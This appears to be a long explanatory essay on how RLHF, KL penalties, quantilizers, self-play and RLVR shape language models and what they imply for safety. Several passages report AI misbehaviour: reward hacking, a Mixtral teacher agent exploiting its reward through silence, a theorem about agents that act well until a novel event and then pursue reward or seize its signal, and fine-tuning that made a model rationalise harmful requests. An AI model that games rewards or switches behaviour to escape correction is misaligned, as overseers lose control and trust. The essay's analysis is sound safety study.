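Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 had a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. On tasks such as summarizing a given text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% of the time, against 41%). The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT used less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

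These comparisons are between InstructGPT and a model with no further training, so they don't measure what the reward contributed. GPT-3 improved with a good prompt, again with supervised fine-tuning, and again with reinforcement learning, so a good part of the improvement came from imitating better demonstrators. But supervised fine-tuning also produced some evidence against log loss as a measure of quality. The model's log loss on demonstrations it hadn't seen began to get worse after one pass through the training demonstrations, but Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes because people preferred the results.

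InstructGPT learned its labellers' preferences, including some they may not have meant to teach. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it wrote that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several factors that might matter. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. InstructGPT also followed harmful instructions more readily than GPT-3 did, producing much more toxic text when a prompt asked for it.

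The researchers considered RLHF to be safety work. Stiennon and colleagues thought that in driving, for example, copying people might be considerably less safe than optimizing for what people prefer. This is plausible, since tired or impatient people drive in ways they would rate badly if they watched a recording. The boat race supported the opposite argument, because there the human players were safe and the reward caused the trouble. Which method is safer depends on whether the demonstrators' lapses are worse than the reward model's errors, and a system that searches for high scores will find more of those errors as it improves.

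### The imitator as an anchor

If training only increases the reward, it ruins the text. Ziegler and colleagues tried this with a reward for positive sentiment, and the model continued a sentence about a woman's love with "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" They prevented it with a penalty for moving away from the original language model. With π for the model in training, π₀ for the imitator it started from, and β for the strength of the penalty, the aim is to maximize

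(average reward of π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

In InstructGPT, π₀ is the model from the first stage, which copies the contractors' demonstrations. Training keeps the new model close to this imitator. Ordinary cloning can't compute this direction of the divergence from recordings of a person, but it is easy to compute here because π₀ is a network that gives a probability for any text.

The best possible π has a simple form:

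π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this distribution π* and substitute it into the objective. The objective then equals β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second part depends on π, and it is largest when the divergence is 0, which means when π is π*.

For example, suppose the imitator gives one of three answers to a medical question, and the reward model has a weakness for long, confident ones:

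| Answer | Imitator | Reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.900 | 0 | 0.757 | 0.005 |
| Careful and correct | 0.099 | 1 | 0.226 | 0.032 |
| Confident, with invented facts | 0.001 | 3 | 0.017 | 0.963 |

With β = 1, the invented answer's weight is 0.001 · e³, or 0.020, and dividing by the total of 1.189 gives a probability of 0.017. The careful answer becomes more than twice as likely, and the invented one is still rare. With β = 0.25, the factor e³ becomes e¹², which is about 163,000, and the model gives the invented answer almost every time. The KL divergence from the imitator is 0.10 in the first case and 6.55 in the second.

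*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets the formula as Bayesian inference, where the imitator supplies the prior probabilities and the reward is evidence that shifts them. On this reading, training without the penalty is no longer inference. The optimal model then gives the single highest-scoring answer every time and loses the variety it learned from people.

Stiennon and colleagues measured what happens as the penalty gets weaker. The summaries improved at first. With more optimization, labellers liked them less and less, although the reward model predicted the opposite, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Their final reward model also had at least one known bias, toward longer summaries, that it could have passed on to the model trained with it. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred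 the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 63% of the time.

The anchor keeps the model's text close to the kind people write, but does little to control its content. A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code once reversed the sign of the reward without removing the pull towards natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to respond to every prompt with only fluent, sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep during the training and didn't notice the problem until it had finished.

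Reinforcement learning made InstructGPT worse at some standard tests, such as translation and answering questions about a passage. Strengthening the anchor by raising β didn't fully fix this on the tests Ouyang and colleagues tried, and it lowered the reward a lot. Mixing in ordinary next-token prediction on GPT-3's original training text worked better, so part of the third stage was imitation too.

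### What closeness to a person guarantees

Jessica Taylor had worked on a simpler version of the question at MIRI before any of these systems existed. She asked how much more harm an agent could do than a person if it started from the actions that person might take and favoured the ones that scored well.

Taylor's agent, called a quantilizer, starts with a base distribution γ over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability, and chooses among those at random, in proportion to γ. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary maximizer.

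The guarantee takes two lines to prove. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q under γ, so rescaling them to add up to 1 multiplies each by 1/q. The other actions get zero. Hence no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which may be anything that isn't negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

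(expected harm from the quantilizer) ≤ (expected harm from the person) / q.

With q = 0.01, expected harm can rise at most a hundredfold. If the person would cause a disaster once in a million tries, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. Nobody has to know what the harm is or write it into the utility function. The quantilizer also has the highest expected utility of any rule that keeps to this limit. The essay *when to use quantilization* also separates the utility the agent is given from a loss it can't see, and uses Taylor's result that a quantilizer's hidden loss is not much worse than the base distribution's.

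Suppose people steer a robot by joystick to make coffee and succeed half the time. If the robot can predict which sequences of movements will work, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 chooses only among successful ones, so it makes coffee every time. If people scald someone in 1 attempt in 1,000, the robot does so in at most 4 in 1,000. A developer can get the same kind of limit by drawing several actions from an imitator and using the best. With 100 draws, the chance that a particular action is drawn, and therefore the chance that it is used, is at most 100 times its original probability.

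MIRI listed the bound's main weaknesses when it announced Taylor's paper. The bound depends heavily on γ. Quantilizers also do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. Through long chains of events, a person's ordinary choices may do great harm and equally great good, which cancel out. The bound allows the harm to grow by a factor of up to 1/q but doesn't guarantee that the good is preserved.

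Repeated decisions cause more trouble. Suppose an AI buys or sells one share every minute, and a person would choose between the two at random. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 that makes each decision separately can at most double the probability of either choice. After a million minutes, the probability of a particular sequence of trades may have doubled a million times. If another computer stores the trades as zeros and ones and runs the file as a program, the sequence could be the code of a dangerous AI. The factor-of-two limit holds for the whole sequence only if the quantilizer chooses all million trades at once, which leaves it very little influence over any single trade.

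A KL limit is weaker than a quantilizer's limit, even when both allow the same divergence. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence from the person of ln 100, or about 4.6. KL divergence is an average, so an agent limited only by the same total of 4.6 could concentrate it on one act. It could take an act that the person would take with a probability of one in a million, and do so 38% of the time. The penalty with a fixed β does cap individual answers when the reward has a limited range R, since none can become more than exp(R/β) times as likely. In the medical example, where R is 3, that is a factor of about 20 with β = 1 and about 163,000 with β = 0.25.

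### When the anchor is only a model of the person

All of these limits are relative to the base distribution. Taylor could assume that this distribution described a person's behavior, but a developer has only a model trained to predict that behavior. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* asks whether an agent that stays close to the model also stays close to the person.

An imitator can have a nearly perfect log loss and still give a 1% probability to an act that the person never commits, as in the driver example. An agent that behaves exactly like this imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person.

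According to the main theorem, the gap can be large enough to make the anchor nearly useless for a capable agent. The theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator that, like the predictor in Christiano's argument about other universes, considers every program and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. For any of these programs, there is a second one that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, such as the computer's clock showing the year 2030, and then predicts whatever actions would earn the agent nearly the maximum reward. Because the two programs have made the same predictions so far, no evidence favours the first, and the second has a lower weight only because it is longer.

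If the extra instructions take 30 bits, programs of the second kind hold at least about a billionth of the total weight. When 2030 arrives, an agent can then switch to pursuing reward while adding at most 30 · ln 2, or 20.8, to its total KL divergence from the imitator. This limit covers all its later actions, because the imitator assigns more probability to reward-seeking as the agent continues. Over a million further actions, the average is at most about 0.00002 per action. Thirty bits is a made-up figure, but the instructions can be short because "maximize the reward" is much easier to describe than human behaviour.

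Training on more human data would hardly help, because the size of the data set doesn't appear in the bound. With more data, more of the simple events have already happened, so the agent just has to wait for a slightly more complicated one. Cohen and his co-authors proved that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compared this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

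This would end in disaster only if two conditions hold. Getting close to the maximum reward must be dangerous in itself, for example because the surest way to do so is to take control of the reward signal, and the agent must be clever enough to find such a strategy. The paper assumes both, and draws on earlier work to argue for the first.

KL divergence is a reasonable choice compared with the alternatives. If the agent's limit is instead on total variation distance, another common measure of how far apart two distributions are, only the actions that maximize the reward become more likely, even when the anchor is a perfect copy of the person. A KL limit at least prevents the agent from taking actions that have zero probability under the anchor.

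### The teacher who says nothing

No current system resembles the ideal imitator, so the paper tests part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral's base model plays a student in a written conversation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning plays the teacher. A small program rates how positive each of the student's replies sounds, from 0 to 1, and that rating is the teacher's reward. Mixtral's base model also serves as the anchor. Instead of a penalty, the teacher has a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 for the whole 256-token conversation.

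The agents found that they could say nothing, though a kind or encouraging teacher would be one way to get cheerful replies. If the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the program gives an empty reply a neutral rating of 0.5. Empty replies are also short, so many fit into one conversation. With a budget of 20, the agent used much of it at the start to establish the silence, then needed almost none to continue it. It also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more empty replies. With a budget of 10, the agent didn't have enough to change the spacing, and it got empty replies only part of the time.

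A divergence of 10 corresponds to an event with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Very likely, fewer than 1 in 22,000 of the conversations Mixtral learned from had a teacher who kept answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The agent's behavior was therefore probably much further from that of human teachers than from the model's imitation of them.

GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations and usually preferred the one with less optimization. It chose the base model over the agent with a budget of 20 in 89% of pairs, and over the agent with a budget of 10 in 85%. Spreading the same total budget over a longer conversation lowered the divergence per token but didn't make the teachers behave more normally. The agent with a budget of 20 was silent even more often. Developers who watch only the divergence per token could miss this.

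The experiment supports the claim that an agent can use a modest budget to lock a language model into simple behaviour that people don't show, but not the claim that the behaviour will be simple because it maximizes reward. Silence is simple anyway, and it earned a high reward only because of how this program scored an empty reply. The paper says as much, and adds that both the base model and the training were too weak to test the theorem directly. The reward was also crude, and anyone reading a few transcripts would have noticed the problem. RLHF can often correct a failure this visible, since developers can collect new comparisons on the agent's latest outputs and retrain the reward model. That wouldn't help against the kind of agent the theorem is about, which behaves well until an unprecedented event and can't be corrected afterwards.

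The paper proposes changing the anchor to Cohen's cautious imitator, which asks when unsure. As long as this imitator keeps the true model, it never gives an action more probability than the person would. An agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. With any finite limit, the agent can't do something the person would never do. The paper describes this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

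This has the same drawbacks as the cautious imitator. The agent must sometimes stop and ask, and nobody knows how to build a good approximation at the scale of a language model. Cohen and his co-authors were reluctant to recommend a simple ensemble of networks where a catastrophe is possible. They also accepted that anchoring an agent to human behaviour in any way could limit how far it surpasses people, and hoped for "decently-superhuman performance" without disaster.

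Not everyone who works on RLHF disputes that imitation is safer. In an online discussion, one researcher who was unconvinced by the broader case against RLHF agreed that imitation is safer because an imitator won't deliberately do what its demonstrator wouldn't, whereas a model trained on rewards may find creative and harmful ways to score well. But he doubted that RLHF is more likely than imitation to produce a model that deceives its trainers. Some people had cited a model that said it didn't want to be shut down, which he didn't consider reasonable evidence.

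### The anchor in later training

The 2024 paper described all cutting-edge language models as agents trained with a KL penalty that keeps them close to a predictive model. Practice has since become more varied.

One popular method keeps the anchor but has no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, turns the formula for the optimum around. If π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), then the reward must be

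r(y) = β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + a constant.

The constant is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers. Developers can therefore train the model directly on people's choices, using the change in the model's own probabilities as the reward. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out this derivation and addresses how to control β, which still determines how far the model moves from the imitator. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time. With β = 1, the model fits this by making A four times as likely relative to B as it was under the imitator. With β = 0.1, it has to make A about a million times as likely.

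Developers of reasoning models have the opposite worry from Cohen's, that the penalty keeps the model too close to the anchor. *GIFT* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the standard way to train such models, with the penalty measured from the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning pushes the probability of each demonstrated token towards 1 and that of every other token towards 0. If the fine-tuned model gives almost no probability to other ways of solving a problem, the penalty strongly discourages trying them during reinforcement learning.

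Their alternative, a softer kind of imitation, multiplies the base model's probability for the demonstrated token by a fixed factor, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. If the base model gives the demonstrated token 0.2 and another reasonable token 0.3, a factor of 20 changes these to 0.83 and 0.06, while ordinary fine-tuning would aim for 1 and 0. After the same reinforcement learning, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 59.6% on six tests of mathematics and programming when it had started from the softer imitation, compared with 55.1% when it had started from ordinary fine-tuning. For a second model, with 8 billion parameters, the averages were 39.1% and 34.1%. These are small models, but the results suggest that copying demonstrations very exactly can be a worse starting point for reinforcement learning than copying them loosely.

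Other recipes for reasoning models leave out the penalty for moving away from the human-imitator. Its main purposes were to keep the text varied and natural, and to keep the model producing text that the reward model could still score reliably. The second purpose matters less when a program checks whether an answer is right, because there is no learned model of people's preferences to exploit. But the penalty was also the only part of the objective that referred to how a person would do the task. Without it, the human-imitator affects the result only as the starting point for training.

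## AlphaGo Zero and DeepSeek-R1-Zero: training on results without demonstrations

Some systems have learned without first imitating humans. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, had a network that learned to predict human experts' moves and was then improved by reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, started with random moves and trained without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after 36 hours of training it had overtaken the program that beat Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it beat that program by 100 games to 0.

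AlphaGo Zero uses a single neural network that takes a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 continuations, using the network to choose which ones to explore. This search usually favours better moves than the network does alone, so the network is trained to match it. For example, if the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.2, but the search runs 400 simulations on A and 1,200 on B, training pushes the network's probabilities towards 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. Training also pushes its estimate of the winner towards the actual result. The improved network then guides the next search.

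AlphaGo Zero is technically still an imitator, because it learns moves with log loss, as in behaviour cloning. But the demonstrator is its own search, which improves because the estimates that guide it are trained to predict who won.

To see what human games would have contributed, Silver and colleagues trained the same kind of network to predict moves from games on an online Go server. It predicted professional players' moves correctly 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. But the self-taught program was the much better player, and overtook the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training. This comparison is a little unfair to imitation because the server games were played by amateurs. A stronger opponent, AlphaGo Master, used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and included some hand-designed features. A larger AlphaGo Zero,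 trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, then began to play new variations more often. It learned surprisingly late how to handle ladders, a kind of capturing sequence that people learn as beginners.

### Why this worked in Go

Go suits this method unusually well. AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules, so it could simulate any continuation and play as many games as its hardware allowed, completing 4.9 million in the first three days. Every finished game also has a winner, and winning is all anyone wants from a Go program, so the reward can't diverge from the goal as the CoastRunners score did. Silver and colleagues still had to choose their scoring rules carefully, because the rules people normally use don't give a clear score if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their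 territory.

AlphaGo Zero could learn even from its first games, because two players who move at random still produce a winner. In most other tasks, random behaviour almost never succeeds.

### Sixteen attempts at each problem

Mathematics problems with numerical answers share some of these advantages. A program can check the answers, and a model can try the same problem many times. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) defines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as training a model to maximize rewards from checkable results, such as correct answers or code that passes its tests.

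DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used RLVR to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, presents the model, and a longer report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the details. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer. For each problem, the model wrote 16 solutions, drawing each token from its own probabilities. For math problems, a program compared the final answer with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it ran the code on a set of tests. Solutions also earned a reward for following the template's format, but nothing scored the quality of the reasoning.

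The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each solution against the others in its group:

A = (reward − group's mean reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes a solution's tokens more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. For example, if a group of four solutions to a problem whose answer is 12 end in 12, 10, 10 and 7, their rewards (ignoring the reward for format) are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct solution has an A of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has an A of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If three of the four had been correct, each of those would have had an A of 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. A rare success or failure therefore has the largest effect. If all four solutions are right or all four are wrong, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing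 from the problem.

This calculation doesn't depend on how a person would solve the problem. As long as the final answer is 12, a solution that no person would write counts as much as one from a textbook, and so does one that reaches 12 through faulty reasoning.

The training included a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, but the penalty was very weak (β = 0.001). DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training every 400 steps. Training lasted 10,400 steps, so the reference model was the original model, trained on human text, for only about the first 4% of training. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a model may move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference model balances stability against freedom to explore.

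During training, the model wrote about 5.3 million solutions. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Using the most common answer from several attempts raised this to 86.7%, far above the average human competitor's score. The model's solutions became longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. DeepSeek hadn't given it demonstrations of reconsidering steps, but people do this in some of the text the base model learned from.

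DeepSeek had deliberately left out supervised fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried, partly because written solutions often omit the reflection and checking that went into them. They also claimed, too broadly, that a model trained to copy human reasoning can't do better than its examples. The small chess models of 2024 beat the players they had copied. But R1-Zero's training could also reward a method that none of its examples contained.

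### Why R1 used demonstrations again

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single solution. The reward gave it no reason to do otherwise. It was also weak at writing and open-ended questions, which its training hadn't covered. DeepSeek therefore went back to the base model and trained a second model, R1, in four stages. Here are two test scores for R1-Zero and for R1 after each stage:

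| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| R1, stage 1 | Imitation of a few thousand readable solutions | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| R1, stage 3 | Imitation of a larger set, including writing and other general tasks | 78.1% | 78.1% |
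| R1, stage 4 | Reinforcement learning with both checked answers and preferences | 79.8% | 83.3% |

The first round of imitation made the model much better than R1-Zero at following instructions, but worse at mathematics. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss in mathematics. For the third stage, the stage-2 model wrote many candidate solutions and DeepSeek kept the best. These and the general examples totaled about 800,000, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

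The demonstrations in the first stage were only partly human. DeepSeek had R1-Zero write the solutions, then kept those that were readable and had correct answers. People rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more of it using their versions as examples, and people checked the results. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the motive as mainly "product-driven", since users find reasoning more engaging when it resembles a person's thoughts. R1-Zero usually writes "we" or avoids the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". The paper warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that it mostly reflects DeepSeek's design choices. R1's human-sounding reasoning is therefore poor evidence that it solves problems as people do.

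In the second stage, DeepSeek also rewarded the model for the proportion of its words that were in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance.

In the fourth stage, a reward model scored how helpful the answers were. It had learned from 66,000 comparisons judged by DeepSeek-V3 rather than by people. DeepSeek used preference rewards only for the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because the model could learn to exploit those rewards.

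### The human text under R1-Zero

R1-Zero is less like AlphaGo Zero than its name suggests. AlphaGo Zero started with random parameters, whereas R1-Zero started with a model that had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly of human text. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that these included a lot of mathematics and code, which let the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

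R1-Zero could hardly have learned without pretraining on human text. A network with random parameters, choosing each token from 100,000 possibilities, would write a particular five-token answer about once in 10²⁵ attempts. Every solution in a group would therefore get the same reward of 0, and training would never begin. R1-Zero's base model solved AIME problems 15.6% of the time on average. If a model has that chance of solving a problem, about 93% of groups of 16 solutions will contain at least one correct one. People also supplied many of the problems, including mathematics questions from exams and competitions. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to check whether they are correct.

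*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) tested how much a model must learn from text before rewards can help. It trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved during training. After 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of a set of grade-school problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 18% in the best of four runs, but some runs barely improved. After about 10 billion tokens, the results were reliable, and reinforcement learning alone did as well as imitating worked solutions before using rewards.

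On harder competition problems, training with rewards alone never worked as well as training the model to imitate worked solutions, even when the researchers started from the latest copies of the model. This model is small, though, and DeepSeek's result shows that a much larger one can do without such examples. Researchers still dispute whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or mostly brings out ones it already has.

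### Imitating other models

Training on checked results spread quickly. By February 2026, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* described the standard sequence for language models as pretraining to predict text, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used all three steps for its V4 models, released in preview in 2026. After pretraining, it trained a separate specialist model for each of several fields, using fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with GRPO. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a technical commentary, lists mathematics, code and agents among these fields and says that a model supplies the reward for tasks that are hard to check.

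DeepSeek then combined the specialists by training one model to imitate them. Imitation remains a large part of training, but the demonstrations increasingly come from other models, even when nobody plans it. DeepSeek reports that it added no synthetic data to the pretraining of V3-Base, but that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

Imitating another model can be very effective. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter model solve mathematics problems, kept 20,480 solutions with correct answers, and trained a 14-billion-parameter base model on them with ordinary log loss. The base model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 14.7% to 66.0%. It rose to only 17.0% when they trained it on the same solutions with the long reasoning removed, leaving just the final step-by-step explanations. This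 supports DeepSeek's view that polished solutions leave out much of what a model needs to learn.

The training, which consisted only of mathematics, also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. In its reasoning, the model would first justify a request, for example as serving educational purposes, and then answer it. The effect was much smaller without the long reasoning. A model can therefore pick up dangerous habits from demonstrations that contain nothing harmful.

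DeepSeek used a different method, on-policy distillation, to combine its specialists. The student model writes its own answer, and the teacher model gives a probability for every token in it. Training then reduces KL(student ‖ teacher), which developers can't compute from recordings of a person. As in DAgger, the student gets corrections to its own attempts, but no person has to spend time providing them. Using this divergence and correcting the student's own attempts both improve on behaviour cloning, and would have helped with the original safety proposals, but they are easy to do only because the demonstrator is a machine.

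On-policy distillation also provides more information than a program that checks answers. A 1,000-token solution gets one reward from the program but 1,000 probabilities from the teacher. But the teacher may be confidently wrong. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) combines the two signals so that a correct solution never gets a negative reward and an incorrect one never gets a positive reward. The AllSpark team's *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) instead tests whether the teacher is reliable on each problem before using its guidance. Students trained this way did better at mathematics, programming and following instructions than students trained using the teacher's guidance on every problem.

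### Silver and Sutton's case against human data

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue for moving beyond human data in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver worked on AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They accept that AI can reach competence in many human abilities through imitation, but think imitation alone is unlikely to take it beyond people in many important subjects. They argue that the supply of human text that can still improve a strong model is running out, and that this text doesn't contain new theorems and scientific discoveries. They expect AI to learn mostly from the results of its own actions. Their example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

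Silver and Sutton also argue that an imitator inherits its demonstrators' mistaken ideas. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People corrected such ideas by testing them against the world, and they think AI will have to do the same.

Silver and Sutton's argument applies to RLHF too. A person who rates a plan before anyone tries it may undervalue a good one, and the agent then can't learn to prefer it. Christiano had accepted a similar limit for approval-directed agents. Silver and Sutton would instead use "grounded" rewards, which come from the effects of an action. For a health assistant, these might combine a user's resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity.

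Choosing which effects to reward is harder outside games and mathematics. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning didn't move from simulated tasks with exact rewards to open-ended problems. They suggest that a neural network could choose and combine measurements to suit the user's goal, and adjust the reward when the user is dissatisfied. The reward would then depend on a learned model again, which DeepSeek had avoided for R1-Zero because such models are vulnerable to reward hacking.

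Silver and Sutton accept that their approach increases some safety risks. Agents that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to intervene, and may be harder to understand if they stop thinking in human terms. But Silver and Sutton expect the time needed for real-world experiments to slow AI's self-improvement. They also say that such an agent could notice that its behaviour is upsetting people and change it, and that people could gradually correct a bad reward. Gradual correction works only if people notice a problem in time and the agent lets them fix it.

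## The dispute over how much current models owe to imitation

Models like R1-Zero learn first from human text and then from rewards. How much each stage contributes matters for safety, because Cohen and Hutter's reassurance covers only what imitation produces. Steven Byrnes doubts that pure imitation can take AI very far, but he argued in a July 2026 essay that language models still owe most of their abilities to it. He counts both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning as imitation, except when the demonstrations come from a model trained on rewards. He grants that RLVR makes a huge practical difference, but thinks imitation contributes far more.

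### Bits from text and bits from rewards

In pretraining, the model learns something from every token. If 100,000 tokens were equally likely to come next, finding out which one did would convey log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits. In RLVR, a model may write hundreds of thousands of tokens and then find out only whether it succeeded, which is at most 1 bit. If it succeeds 1% of the time, the average is 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly always failure, as expected. Toby Ord estimates in Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that RL provides about a millionth as much information per unit of computing as pretraining. Ord warns that this information is the most a model could learn, and that it may learn far less.

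Byrnes uses a less extreme ratio. He suggests that if RLVR takes half of the training compute, it might supply 0.01% of the information, and about 0.01% of the changes to the model's parameters unless the learning rates are drastically different. The claim about parameters is weaker, because a single bit of information can cause a large update. As a commenter pointed out, when an attempt succeeds, training raises the probability of every token in it, much as pretraining on that text would.

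He also counts "bits of selection", which are the number of times the chance of success has to double. Suppose a network with random parameters has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of accomplishing some task, imitation raises this to 0.1%, and RL raises it to 90%. Then

imitation: log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁰⁰) = 97 · log₂ 10 ≈ 322 bits,

RL: log₂(0.9 / 0.001) = log₂ 900 ≈ 10 bits.

Imitation gets 97% of the credit. Byrnes made up the figures, but realistic ones would probably be lopsided too, because a random network would have a minuscule chance of succeeding at almost any task that requires a long answer. As he accepts, the credit doesn't measure usefulness, since a system that works 0.1% of the time is nearly worthless. The method also gives almost no credit for reliability. Raising the success rate from 90% to 99.9% makes failures a hundred times rarer but counts as only 0.15 bits.

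### Readable reasoning and purchased data

Byrnes's next piece of evidence is that people can still read most of what models write while reasoning. Rewards for correct answers usually ignore the reasoning, so they don't keep it readable, and he would expect heavy training on such rewards to turn it into something like random tokens. Reasoning traces have become odd in places, but they are still much closer to ordinary language than to random tokens.

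However, developers have sometimes kept the reasoning readable on purpose, as DeepSeek did with R1. Commenters on the essay also objected that a transformer has to pass its longer chains of reasoning through text, so it may keep using language even if RL has greatly changed how it chooses what to write. Byrnes replied that a complete transformation would still show in the text. A teenager starting number theory couldn't follow the notes she will later write as a research mathematician, even the parts in plain words. That seems right for a complete transformation, but RL could still have changed the models quite a lot.

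His third piece of evidence is that AI companies keep paying for human demonstrations, especially experts' written reasoning. He cites an estimate that each company spends $10 billion to $15 billion a year on data, but this seems to include tasks for RL, and he couldn't separate the two. Other reports suggest that the money is moving towards RL. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that Scale AI, which supplies data to several leading developers, now works mostly on RL. Barber and Denain, in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on RL environments, the simulated settings and checkable tasks in which models train. The spending on demonstrations shows that developers still find imitation worth paying for, but not that it matters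 more than RL.

### A thousand attempts at one problem

Experiments can test the question more directly by giving the base model many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Pass@k is the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. Suppose reinforcement learning (RL) raises the chance of success on a single attempt from 1% to 50%. With 256 attempts, the base model's chance is 92% and the RL-trained model's is almost 100%. If the trained model's lead shrinks like this as attempts increase, RL has mostly made it quicker to find solutions that the base model could already produce.

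Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this comparison on mathematical, programming and picture-based problems. Their mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and most came from the Qwen2.5 family. The models trained with RL had a higher success rate when given one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up with the RL models and then passed them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, RL raised the one-attempt success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the success rate within 256 attempts gradually fell.

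A model can fall behind this way because RL concentrates its answers on approaches that have worked before. If the favoured approach is wrong for some problem, the RL-trained model mostly repeats the mistake on further attempts, while the base model eventually produces a different approach.

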